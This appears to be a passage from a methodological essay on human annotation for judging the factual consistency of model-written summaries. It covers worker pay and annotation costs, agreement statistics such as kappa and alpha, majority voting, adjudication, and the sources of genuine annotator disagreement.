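| | | One answer from a search engine | $2.50 | – |

Wang and colleagues took their hourly pay figure from TurkerView, a site where Mechanical Turk workers reviewed tasks. That figure implies that workers finished a $1 task in under four minutes. Liu and colleagues' rates imply that each summary took six to ten minutes.

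Subbiah and colleagues paid each annotator a fixed $100 for the whole job. Reading the 32 stories and 96 summaries once takes almost five hours at 130 words per minute. At that speed, annotators earned at most about $20 an hour, since they also had to compare each summary sentence with the story and justify the errors they marked.

These rates were probably better than most on Mechanical Turk, which had no minimum. Kauffman, who turned to the site in 2015 after an illness made working from home necessary, writes that a handful of institutions adopted fair-pay guidelines. Kauffman rejects the argument that workers chose to accept low pay, saying there was "no meaningful choice".

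### What QASemConsistency cost

Cattan and colleagues state no hourly rate, but their payments and item counts are enough to calculate the cost of the labels. Three workers completed each HIT. Biographies have a range because the paper gives two counts, 34 and 36. The last column shows how quickly a worker had to judge each pair, including reading time, to earn $15 an hour.

| | HITs | Pay for three workers | Pairs | Cost per labelled pair | Time per pair at $15 an hour |
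|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 37 | $166.50 | 693 | 24 cents | 19 seconds |
| Biographies | 17 or 18 | $153 or $162 | 1,109 | 14 to 15 cents | 11 to 12 seconds |
| Search answers | 41 | $307.50 | 1,296 | 24 cents | 19 seconds |
| Total | 95 or 96 | $627 or $636 | 3,098 | 20 cents | 16 seconds |

A news HIT paid $15 an hour if it took six minutes and $9 an hour if it took ten. Reading an average XSum article takes more than three minutes, so a worker aiming for six had less than three left for about 19 pairs. Some of those pairs needed no separate judgement after the first step. Biography HITs paid twice as much but contained more than three times as many pairs, so they were probably the worst-paid part of the job.

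The total of roughly $630 covers only the labels, not the screening of the generated pairs, the training or the researchers' own time. Roit and colleagues, who developed the training method, paid each of 30 trainees for about two hours. At $15 an hour, training on that scale would cost $900, more than all the labels. That cost would be spread over more labels in a larger project, or if the same workers stayed for several projects.

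### Three crowd workers or one fact-checker

Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 atomic facts, depending on the model, so each fact cost 10 to 15 cents. Only a tenth of the HITs had a second worker, so this cost is better compared with the 7 cents or so that Cattan and colleagues paid for one worker's judgement of one pair than with 20 cents per pair.

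Facts and pairs also differ in size, so cost per sentence is a better comparison. For biographies, Cattan and colleagues paid about 70 cents per sentence for three workers, while Min and colleagues paid 41 to 65 cents, usually for one fact-checker. A project can therefore hire three trained crowd workers or one freelance expert for a similar amount.

The freelancers did more for their pay, however. They had to find the evidence in Wikipedia, whereas Cattan and colleagues' workers were given the right page. The freelancers also revised the list of facts and corrected the text. Even so, the method was too expensive to use on every new model. Min and colleagues estimated that having people check another 6,500 biographies would cost $26,000, and built an automatic checker instead.

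### Extra workers, discarded work and fees

Researchers often need more judgements than they first planned, because workers disagree or fail the checks. If *C* is the pay for one worker to judge every text once, *w* the number of workers per text, *d* the share of submissions that researchers pay for but discard and replace, and *f* the platform's fee, the total is

C × w × (1 + f) ÷ (1 − d)

According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, the site charged a fee of 20 percent of rewards and bonuses, plus another 20 percent of the reward for HITs with ten or more workers. The site has since closed, so these rates matter only for estimating the cost of older projects. Researchers can look up their past transactions through January 28, 2027, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026).

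Prolific requires researchers to pay participants at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. It also charges its own fee, on which researchers may owe VAT. Usercall's *Prolific Cost*, a vendor's guide, puts the fee for corporate customers at 42.8 percent in 2026. Universities and non-profits should check their own rate before budgeting.

For QASemConsistency, *C* is $209, using the lower count of biographies:

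| Workers per text | Submissions discarded | Fee | Total | Per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | None | $627 | 20 cents |
| 3 | None | 20% | $752 | 24 cents |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | $941 | 30 cents |
| 5 | None | 20% | $1,254 | 40 cents |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | $1,568 | 51 cents |
| 5 | 20% | 42.8% | $1,865 | 60 cents |

Adding a third worker only where the first two disagree saves little if each task contains many units. If two workers agree on 90 percent of pairs, and disagreements are spread at random, they will agree on all 19 pairs in a news HIT only about 14 percent of the time, so the other 86 percent of HITs would still need a third worker. That worker could judge only the disputed pairs, but would have to read the article first.

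### When annotators have to find the evidence

Checking costs much more when annotators don't know which document contains the answer. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. A professional annotation company supplied three annotators, who each spent about three minutes per claim. The company charged about $2.50 per judgement, or $7.50 per claim.

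Software collected up to ten web pages for each claim, and annotators read them in order until they could decide. They also recorded the passage they relied on and rated the claim's importance. In 29 percent of cases, the final label was that the pages did not settle the claim, which annotators could establish only by going through all of them. The work would presumably have taken longer if annotators had also had to search for the pages.

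Each claim cost about 37 times as much as Cattan and colleagues' 20 cents per pair, but much of the gap comes from the hourly rate rather than the work of finding evidence. The company charged $14,632 for 294 hours, or about $50 an hour, which is not what the annotators earned. At $15 an hour, the same work would have cost $2.25 per claim, still about 11 times as much as a pair. A project can therefore save a lot of money if it can supply the right document in advance.

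### Pay that depends on passing checks

Wang and colleagues paid 15 cents for every submission and the other 85 cents only if the worker passed checks on speed, attention and written reasons. This is gentler than rejecting the work, because a worker who misses the bonus keeps the base pay and a clean approval record. Terms.Law's *Amazon MTurk Terms of Service* notes that researchers on Mechanical Turk could withhold the entire payment with little justification, and workers had few ways to appeal.

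The scheme also reduces the cost of failed submissions. Wang and colleagues needed 1,422 annotations. If a fifth of submissions failed the checks and had to be replaced, paying everyone $1 would cost $1,778, while paying only 15 cents for failures would cost $1,475. The scheme saves about $300 by paying less to the workers who failed, some of whom did the work honestly.

A careful worker who spends four minutes on the task and gets one control sentence wrong earns the equivalent of $2.25 an hour, less than a third of the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The control sentence itself may be flawed. Workers also depend on the researcher to pay the bonus. Amazon Mechanical Turk automatically approved unreviewed work after 30 days, which released the base pay but not the bonus.

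Withholding the bonus is also a weak deterrent. Someone who clicks through the task in 30 seconds and fails every check still makes $18 an hour from the base pay, while a careful worker who takes four minutes and passes every check makes $15. Researchers therefore have to block people who fail repeatedly, which reduces the need to make most of the pay conditional.

A fairer pay scheme would guarantee a decent hourly rate and add a small bonus for passing. On Prolific, where bonuses come on top of the base reward, a four-minute task needs a base of at least 54 cents to meet the minimum of $8 an hour. Researchers could keep the total at $1 by offering a 46-cent bonus.

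### Whether higher pay improves the labels

Prolific tells researchers that pay affects recruitment speed and response quality, though it has an interest in this advice because it sells access to the participants. It also cites a study of Mechanical Turk participants which concluded that fair pay and realistic completion times strongly affected the quality of data they were willing to provide. Workers who are willing to try harder can still misread an article.

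A higher piece rate pays workers more for every task, whether or not they read carefully, so it could easily bring in more submissions without making them more accurate.

The annotation projects don't show whether higher pay improves agreement. Tang and colleagues paid $15 an hour and got alphas of 0.04 to 0.31, while Sadat and colleagues paid $10 and got 0.55. Liu and colleagues paid $12 and got 0.53 for whether a summary contained any error. The tasks differ too much for these results to show that low pay is harmless, but good pay didn't guarantee agreement. Schmidtová and colleagues offered a bonus for passing attention checks, and three quarters of their workers still failed them.

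Subbiah and colleagues compared platforms by giving the same summaries to four workers from Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk group judged 97 percent of the summaries consistent with the stories and the Upwork group 64 percent, while the researchers judged only 45 percent consistent. This is a good reason to choose the platform carefully, but it is weak evidence about the effect of pay, because the two sites attract different people.

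To test properly whether pay affects accuracy, researchers could randomly assign workers to, say, $8, $12 or $16 an hour after they sign up, give them all the same pairs, and compare their answers with expert labels. The researchers could top up everyone's pay to the highest rate afterwards so that nobody loses out.

Such a test would also show whether to spend extra money on better pay or on more workers. Three workers at $15 an hour cost as much as five at $9. If each of the five is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 94 percent of the time. The three better-paid workers would each have to be right about 85 percent of the time to match that. If workers tend to make the same mistakes, extra votes help less, and a smaller gain in accuracy would justify the higher rate.

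## Calculating agreement and combining the answers

After the workers finish, each unit has several answers. Researchers first calculate how well the workers agreed, then combine each unit's answers into one label.

### Raw agreement

Suppose a model summarizes the ferry story as "A ferry ran aground in thick fog near Port Hale late on Tuesday, and a lifeboat crew evacuated 40 people." The news item mentions 40 passengers and Tuesday night, but no fog. Three workers judge six question-answer pairs:

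| Question-answer pair | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ran aground? A ferry | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Where did something run aground? Near Port Hale | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| In what did something run aground? Thick fog | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| When did something run aground? Late on Tuesday | Not supported | Supported | Not supported |
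| Who evacuated someone? A lifeboat crew | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Who was evacuated? 40 people | Supported | Supported | Not supported |

With three workers, "raw agreement" can mean several things:

| Definition | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of pairs on which all three workers agree | 67% |
| Chance that two randomly chosen workers agree on a pair | 78% |
| Average share of workers who gave the majority answer | 89% |

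The second figure counts each unanimous pair as 1 and each split as 1/3, because only one of the three possible combinations of two workers agrees. The average is (4 + 2/3) ÷ 6.

The third definition produces the highest number. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had three Mechanical Turk workers judge each of 4,942 summary sentences. They report that 91 percent of workers agreed with the majority. With two options and three workers, this figure can't fall below 67 percent, and workers choosing at random would average 75 percent. By the second definition, the same workers agreed about 82 percent of the time.

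### Correcting for chance

Kappa compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement that chance would produce, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

The numerator is the workers' observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and the denominator is the largest value that difference could take. Kappa is negative when workers agree less often than expected by chance.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formulas for the two main versions. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more workers. If *s* of *n* workers call a unit supported and *u* call it not supported, their agreement on that unit is

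[s × (s − 1) + u × (u − 1)] ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

Pₒ is the average over all units, which is 0.78 for the ferry summary. For Pₑ, Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's answers. Twelve of the 18 answers are "supported" and six are "not supported", so two answers drawn at random match with probability (12/18)² + (6/18)² = 0.56. Kappa is therefore

(0.78 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 0.50

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, using how often each one gives each answer to calculate the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ). Workers A and B agree on five of the six pairs, so Pₒ is 0.83. A answers "supported" for four pairs and B for five, so Pₑ is (4/6 × 5/6) + (2/6 × 1/6) = 0.61, and kappa is 0.57.

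Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the ferry example, Dₒ is 0.22. Dₑ is the chance that two of the 18 answers differ when they are drawn at random without putting the first one back, which is 2 × 12 × 6 ÷ (18 × 17) = 0.47. Alpha is therefore 0.53, slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa. With thousands of answers, the difference is negligible.

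Alpha's main advantage is flexibility. It works with any number of annotators and any measurement scale, as *MentalMARBERT* (2026) notes in explaining its choice of statistic. It can also handle missing answers, and on a rating scale it can treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5.

### When most units are supported

Suppose two annotators judge 100 units and disagree on ten, five in each direction. Their raw agreement is 90 percent, but kappa depends on how common errors are:

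| | Half of the units supported | 90% of the units supported |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "supported" | 45 | 85 |
| Both say "not supported" | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness in the annotators' agreement about which units contain errors. When half of 100 units are supported, each annotator finds 50 errors and the other confirms 45 of them. When 90 are supported, each finds 10 errors and the other confirms only 5.

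If a share *p* of all answers are "not supported", the chance that a second annotator confirms an error found by the first is

p + κ × (1 − p)

This formula is useful for reading published scores, because the same kappa means something different when errors are rare.

Kappa can fall to zero or below when nearly all the labels are the same. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality rating even though the ratings matched exactly in 78.6 percent of cases. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 for some sets of items because one annotator gave every item in the set the same label. If one annotator always answers "supported", the observed and expected agreement both equal the other annotator's share of "supported" answers, so kappa's numerator is zero even if that share is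 99 percent.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, a score that estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, its Pₑ is 2 × p × (1 − p), which shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. In the example above, AC1 rises from 0.80 when half of the units are supported to 0.88 when 90 percent are, even though the annotators then confirm only half of each other's errors. This makes it a poor replacement for kappa in a project meant to find errors. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the share of each label and the share of errors that a second annotator confirmed.

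### Where "fair" and "substantial" come from

Papers often describe a kappa in words. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, traces this habit to a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch:

| Kappa | Grade |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

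Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary, and other researchers use different cutoffs. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for classroom research, cites recommended minimums from 0.4 to 0.8. It favours the higher minimums where definitions leave no room for judgement and mistakes could do serious harm.

Krippendorff's own standard for alpha is also strict. An alpha of 0.8 or more is good, one from 0.67 to 0.8 allows only tentative conclusions, and researchers should discard data with a lower alpha. Wang and colleagues called their alphas of 0.51 and 0.34 "moderate" and "fair", but by Krippendorff's standard they should have discarded both sets of labels.

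Researchers sometimes keep ratings that fall below the agreement limit they cite. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, applied Krippendorff's limit to two experts' ratings of summaries and forum posts. One of the nine alphas was 0.63, but they kept the ratings because that alpha was only 0.04 below the limit.

The choice of agreement statistic can matter as much as the limit. When the same experts rated how well the summaries avoided repetition, their kappa was 0.52 but their alpha was 0.80, probably because kappa treated neighbouring ratings on the five-point scale as complete disagreement.

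### Published scores

One more study matters for comparison because QASemConsistency reuses its summaries. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, hired two people with extensive experience of judging summaries, who marked the wrong words in 600 of them. The table lists the agreement scores of the main projects:

| Study | Unit | Texts or question | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Sentence | CNN/DailyMail | Alpha | 0.51 |
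| | | XSum | Alpha | 0.34 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Sentence | Is there an error? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.58 |
| | | Which kind of error? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.39 |
| Cao and Wang | Highlighted words | CNN/DailyMail | Fleiss' kappa | 0.45 |
| | | XSum | Fleiss' kappa | 0.35 |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole summary | Any extrinsic error? | Alpha | 0.56 |
| | | Any intrinsic error? | Alpha | 0.19 |
| Min and colleagues | Atomic fact | InstructGPT biographies | Raw agreement | 96% |
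| | | ChatGPT biographies | Raw agreement | 90% |
| | | PerplexityAI biographies | Raw agreement | 88% |
| Cattan and colleagues | Question-answer pair | News summaries | Fleiss' kappa | 0.72 |
| | | Biographies | Fleiss' kappa | 0.78 or 0.79 |
| | | Search answers | Fleiss' kappa | 0.67 |

Cattan and colleagues' paper gives 0.78 for biographies in its table and 0.79 in its text.

These numbers can't be used to rank the studies, because only Min and colleagues' percentages include agreement by chance. Their published label shares allow a rough correction, assuming that one annotator used each label as often as the other did. This gives kappas of about 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI. The raw figures for InstructGPT and PerplexityAI differ by only eight percentage points, but their kappas differ by 0.20, because most of PerplexityAI's facts were supported,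 which made chance agreement higher.

The gap between Liu and colleagues' two alphas, 0.56 for extrinsic errors and 0.19 for intrinsic ones, also exaggerates the difference in how often workers agreed. In their full dataset, 59 percent of summaries had an extrinsic error and 22 percent had an intrinsic one. If the 100 summaries used to measure agreement had the same shares, two workers gave the same answer about 78 percent of the time for extrinsic errors and 72 percent for intrinsic ones. Much of the gap in alpha arises because intrinsic errors are rarer. The low alpha for intrinsic errors is still a serious problem, because if one worker reported an intrinsic error, a second would confirm it only about 37 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for extrinsic errors.

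Cao and Wang's annotators had a harder task than the others because they had to choose the words to mark and classify each marked passage as an intrinsic error, an extrinsic error or outside knowledge that Wikipedia confirmed. Two annotators could both object to a phrase and still disagree about its category. Cattan and colleagues' workers answered yes or no about ready-made pairs, so their agreement of 0.72, up from 0.35 on summaries from the same collection, was on a different question.

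### Does the small unit deserve the credit?

Cattan and colleagues attribute their high agreement to the small unit. Similarly, Pagnoni and colleagues got lower agreement in a pilot where workers rated whole summaries on a scale, and they switched to sentences.

Cattan and colleagues had other advantages besides the small unit. They trained their workers and removed confusing questions before the task began. Simple biography pairs such as "Who is an actress? Roselyn Sanchez" were probably easy, since GPT-4o did better on them than on the rest.

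The two-step procedure can also raise kappa, because rejecting one answer settles every pair that shares it. Suppose the ferry summary had two more pairs with the answer "thick fog". All three workers would agree on both without making another decision, and kappa would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. If the workers instead split on the two extra pairs as they did on "40 people", kappa would fall to 0.25.

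Min and colleagues' results also make it doubtful that question-answer pairs produce more agreement than atomic facts do. Cattan and colleagues took their biographies from Min and colleagues' collection, and the estimated kappas of 0.73 to 0.93 for atomic facts are about as high as the 0.78 they got with question-answer pairs. Min and colleagues' annotators were freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit either. Small units probably increase agreement, but these scores don't show by how much.

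### Majority vote

The usual way to combine the answers is to take the one that most workers gave. If each worker is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3 × p² × (1 − p)

The first term covers the cases in which all three are right, and the second those in which exactly two are. For *p* = 0.8, the result is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The same reasoning gives the other figures in this table:

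| Accuracy of each worker | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

Voting works very well if the workers are good, helps little if they are barely better than chance, and does harm if most of them are wrong. This last case can arise even with good workers, because a unit that contains a trap may fool most of them.

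Workers who read the same misleading sentence often make the same mistake, so their errors aren't really independent. Suppose each worker is still right 80 percent of the time, but all of them misread the same 10 percent of units. On the remaining units, each is right 89 percent of the time:

| | Independent mistakes | 10% of units misread by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 86.9% |
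| Majority of five | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Majority of nine | 98.0% | 89.9% |

With shared mistakes, adding workers cannot raise the accuracy of the majority labels above 90 percent. Yet if half of the units are supported, kappa is 0.36 with independent mistakes and 0.64 with the shared ones, so the workers who agree more produce the less accurate majority labels.

### Stricter rules

Researchers can require more than a simple majority. *FEQA* counted a sentence as meaningful only if at least four of five workers said it made sense. A project could apply such a rule to either label, and the choice greatly affects the result.

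Suppose 10 of 100 units are truly unsupported and each worker judges any unit correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule | Units marked "not supported" | Share of these that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| One worker decides | 26 | 31% |
| Majority of three | 18 | 49% |
| Majority of five | 15 | 64% |
| Four of five must say "supported", or the unit counts as an error | 34 | 30% |
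| Four of five must say "not supported", or the unit counts as supported | 8 | 92% |

Even a majority vote of five annotators overstates the error rate by almost half, because there are nine times as many supported units to misjudge as unsupported ones. Requiring four votes for "supported" catches nearly every error but marks many supported units as errors. Requiring four votes for "not supported" is better for collecting clear examples of errors, but it misses about a quarter of the errors.

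A project could also label only the units on which four workers agree. In this example, about 26 percent of units would have no label, and 99 percent of the labels would be right. However, the unlabeled units would include most of the difficult ones, so an automatic checker tested on the rest would look better than it is.

Combining the labels of several units can magnify mistakes. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, merged the workers' labels for each sentence and then marked a summary as incorrect if any of its sentences was. A flawless three-sentence summary is therefore marked correct only if all three labels are right, which happens only 72 percent of the time if each label is 89.6 percent accurate. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the majority votes for a summary's sentences, so one wrong label changes the score of a three-sentence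 summary by a third rather than changing the whole summary from correct to incorrect.

### Discussion and further judges

In adjudication, annotators settle disagreements by discussing them, or another judge decides. Cao and Wang's two annotators, who saw two summaries of each article, discussed and resolved their differences after every 50 articles. Such discussions can also improve later annotations, because the annotators apply what they agreed on to the next 50 articles.

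Researchers should calculate agreement before annotators discuss their ratings, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* did. In Iskender and colleagues' study, by contrast, two experts often diverged in their first ratings, then met to explain their reasons and work out more detailed criteria. The published scores come from after that meeting, so they show that the experts could reach a common view, but not that two new experts would independently arrive at the same ratings.

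A further judge makes good use of an expert's limited time. Two workers who are each right 80 percent of the time will agree on the right answer for 64 percent of units, agree on the wrong one for 4 percent and disagree on 32 percent. If an expert who is right 95 percent of the time decides the disputed units, the final accuracy is

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.95 = 94.4%

Having two workers label each unit and an expert settle their disagreements is about as accurate as taking the majority of five workers, and the expert reviews only a third of the units. The expert never sees the 4 percent of units on which both workers made the same mistake.

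### Giving better workers more weight

A majority vote gives every worker the same influence, which wastes information if some are much better than others. Suppose one worker is right 95 percent of the time and two others are each right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right 82 percent of the time, so the researchers would do better to follow the best worker alone.

Researchers usually don't know which workers are reliable. Programs such as MACE, which Zhang and colleagues used to filter workers, estimate this from the answers. MACE assumes that a worker either knows the right label or guesses according to a personal habit, such as always choosing "supported". It starts with provisional labels and estimates how often each worker guesses. It then gives frequent guessers less weight, recalculates the labels and repeats these steps until the results settle.

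Comparing each worker's answers with the others' can identify someone who clicks at random. It works less well if most workers share a misunderstanding, because a worker who reads carefully then disagrees with the majority and looks unreliable.

Complicated methods of combining ratings don't always improve on simple ones. Iskender and colleagues had 24 workers rate each of 50 German summaries on nine qualities, such as grammar and usefulness, and compared four ways of combining the ratings. For overall quality, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.73 for the plain average, 0.70 for a weighting method called CrowdTruth, 0.65 for MACE and 0.62 for the majority vote. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant for any of the nine qualities. The workers had passed two tests, which may have left few unreliable ones for CrowdTruth and MACE to detect. The ranking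 of methods may also differ for yes/no judgements about factual errors, rather than ratings on the five-point scale used here.

### How many workers are enough?

To test crowdsourced labels for factual errors, Falke and colleagues had two annotators from their laboratory label 140 sentences from 50 summaries and merge their answers into a reference set. Then 14 crowd workers labelled each sentence. The researchers used MACE to combine the answers of different numbers of workers and compared the results with the reference set.

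According to Pagnoni and colleagues, Cohen's kappa between the combined labels and the reference set was about 0.65 with three workers. It levelled off at 0.74 with nine, the number Falke and colleagues used for their main evaluation. If the workers' mistakes had been independent, the combined label should have kept approaching the truth as workers were added. The plateau suggests that the workers shared some mistakes, or that the reference set was sometimes wrong.

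Later papers sometimes misreport this experiment. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) states that agreement between annotators reached 0.75 only with 12 annotations per item. These numbers are slightly different from the original ones, and the kappa compares the crowd's combined label with the laboratory's. Hiring more workers of the same kind makes their combined label more stable but doesn't make the workers agree more with one another.

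Kryściński and colleagues needed human labels to test FactCC, an automatic checker. They tried crowdsourcing, but found the agreement and the quality too low to rely on. They didn't publish the agreement score. Having 12 workers label each of the 1,434 sentences would have required 17,208 judgements, which they considered too expensive, so they labelled the sentences themselves.

That was a reasonable way to get usable labels quickly, but it meant that the people who built the checker also decided what counted as a correct answer. Pagnoni and colleagues later showed that a small group of trained workers could also produce reliable labels. They admitted only workers who scored above 85 percent on a test and kept checking them with artificial errors. On 201 sentences, the majority of three such workers agreed with an expert at a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for nine untrained workers in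 Falke and colleagues' study. The two studies used different summaries and experts, so training may not explain the whole gap. Iskender and colleagues found that the benefit of extra workers levelled off at five to eight, which also suggests that a project with poor agreement should improve its instructions and training before adding workers.

### The reliability of the combined label

The agreement scores above measure the reliability of individual workers' labels. People who use the dataset usually see only the combined labels, which should be more reliable. Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that researchers should report the reliability of both.

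They demonstrated the difference with a collection of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity from 1 to 10. They collected 13 new ratings for every pair on Mechanical Turk in each of two rounds. Alpha was 0.574 between single ratings from the two rounds and 0.940 between the averages of all 13 ratings from each round. Averaging cancelled out much of the individual workers' inconsistency.

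An older formula, named after Spearman and Brown, predicts the reliability of an average of *k* ratings from the reliability *r* of one:

(k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For *r* = 0.574 and *k* = 13, it gives 0.946, very close to the measured value. With three ratings, the prediction is 0.80.

The formula applies to averages. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes on yes/no questions, which most projects on factual errors use to combine their labels. Researchers can still measure the reliability of a majority vote by having two separate groups label the same units, taking the majority in each group and calculating kappa between the two sets of majority labels. In the earlier example, workers are right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. If half of the units are supported, kappa would be 0.36 between single workers, 0.63 between majorities of three and 0.78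 between majorities of five.

Having a second group of workers label every unit doubles the cost, but labeling a sample would be enough. Comparing the two groups' labels shows whether new workers would produce the same ones. But both groups may misread a sentence in the same way, so their labels can agree and still be wrong.

This distinction also affects how to interpret the published scores. Wang et al. and Cattan et al. took a majority of three for every unit, so their final labels are probably more reliable than the individual annotations their alphas and kappas measure. Min et al. had a second annotator for only a tenth of their data, and Liu et al. collected three annotations for only 100 of their 2,561 summaries. Most labels in those two datasets are therefore a single annotator's judgment, so agreement between individual annotators is the right measure of their reliability.

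For intrinsic errors in Liu and colleagues' data, that measure is 0.19. Because the share of workers who report an error is an average, the Spearman-Brown formula can roughly estimate how many workers would make it more reliable. To reach a reliability of 0.80, Liu and colleagues would have needed about 17 workers per summary for intrinsic errors, but only three or four for extrinsic ones.

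## Why careful annotators disagree

Better training and extra workers reduce careless mistakes. They help much less when two annotators read the page carefully and still disagree because the statement or the rule allows either answer.

Min and colleagues sorted cases in which two fact-checkers had labelled the same atomic fact differently:

| Reason for the disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
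| Different interpretations | 21% | Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" |
| Subjective statement | 21% | Boseman "became an African American pioneer" |
| Likely inference | 16% | The cricketer Jack Leach "has since become" a member of the England team, but it is unclear since when |
| Strictness | 11% | A building was Edmonton's "first LEED-certificated building"; Wikipedia calls it the first project there with LEED Gold status |
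| Inconsistent Wikipedia pages | 5% | Tim Fischer became an ambassador in 2008 or 2009 |
| Confused entities | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |
| Annotation mistake | 21% | Leach "is a left-handed batsman", which only the England team's page mentions |

Min and colleagues consider about 70 percent of the disagreements (the first four rows) inherently debatable. The percentages are exactly what 19 cases would give, so their sample was probably very small. With 19 cases, the true share of mistakes could be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. The fact-checkers agreed on about 91 percent of the facts in these biographies, so debatable disagreements affected only about 6 percent of them.

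Chadwick Boseman, an actor, produced one music video. Wikipedia supports the claim that he "was a producer" if that means he produced something, but not if it means that producing was one of his occupations. Two fact-checkers can therefore disagree even if both know about the video. Checking smaller units of text wouldn't help, because the pair "Who was a producer? Chadwick Boseman" contains the same ambiguous word. Requiring at least two productions would make the answers agree, but the cutoff would be arbitrary.

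The statement "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" is harder to classify. His Wikipedia page is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)" and reports his 1931 patent for a metal detector, but it also mentions that Alexander Graham Bell had invented one decades earlier. A fact-checker who relies on the title will accept the statement, while one who reads on may reject it. Min and colleagues count this as a difference of interpretation, but one fact-checker may have read less of the page than the other.

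### Telling a mistake from a real dispute

Careless workers make mistakes on all kinds of units, whereas a debatable unit divides good workers too. To help tell which caused a disagreement, researchers can give the disputed unit to ten new workers. If the answer is clear and each worker is right 90 percent of the time, four or more will get it wrong in about one case in 80. If the unit is evenly debatable, each side will get at least four votes about two thirds of the time.

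A cheaper method is to ask people directly whether a case is debatable. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Four language models checked 1,749 statements from 14 existing collections, and other models assessed their reasoning. The researchers then took 344 cases in which a model had contradicted the human label with apparently sound reasoning, and had two annotators per case judge whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

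If both annotators found nothing debatable, the original label was wrong when they judged the reasoning correct, and the model was wrong when they judged it incorrect. The remaining cases counted as ambiguous, after another round of review to catch the annotators' own mistakes. The researchers found 117 wrong labels, 68 model errors and 159 ambiguous cases. The ambiguous cases make up 9 percent of all statements, which is a minimum because nobody reviewed the statements on which the models and the human label agreed.

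In 38 percent of the ambiguous cases, the main problem was that the reference text gave incomplete or indirect information, such as only a surname when the statement used the full name. The main problem was ambiguous or vague wording in another 30 percent, outside knowledge in 20 percent and numerical precision in 10 percent, such as whether 1,000.3 supports "1,000". Researchers can settle many of the numerical cases by adding a rule on rounding to the instructions, but a rule can't supply information that the reference text leaves out, such as a first name.

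### Rewording

Annotators have little to interpret when a summary copies its source. In the ferry example, suppose the summary instead says "All 40 passengers survived." Most readers would infer this because the lifeboat crew brought everyone ashore, but a strict worker could object that the news item doesn't describe anyone's condition.

*FEQA* compared agreement on sentences from CNN/DailyMail and the more heavily reworded XSum. Agreement here means the average share of workers who gave the majority answer. It was as high as 95 percent on CNN/DailyMail and about 70 percent on XSum, but the 95 percent comes from a single system:

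| | New three-word sequences | "Supported" answers | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | |
| Pointer-generator | 13% | 70% | 77% | 75% |
| FastRL | 50% | 68% | 77% | 74% |
| BottomUp | 42% | 64% | 76% | 72% |
| BertSum | 39% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **XSum** | | | | |
| Pointer-generator | 97% | 40% | 72% | 70% |
| Convolutional model | 99% | 39% | 70% | 71% |
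| BertSum | 98% | 61% | 70% | 70% |

The last column, which isn't from *FEQA*, gives the figures expected by chance if five workers judged each sentence without reading anything and answered "supported" at the rate shown. These figures would be a little lower with more than five workers.

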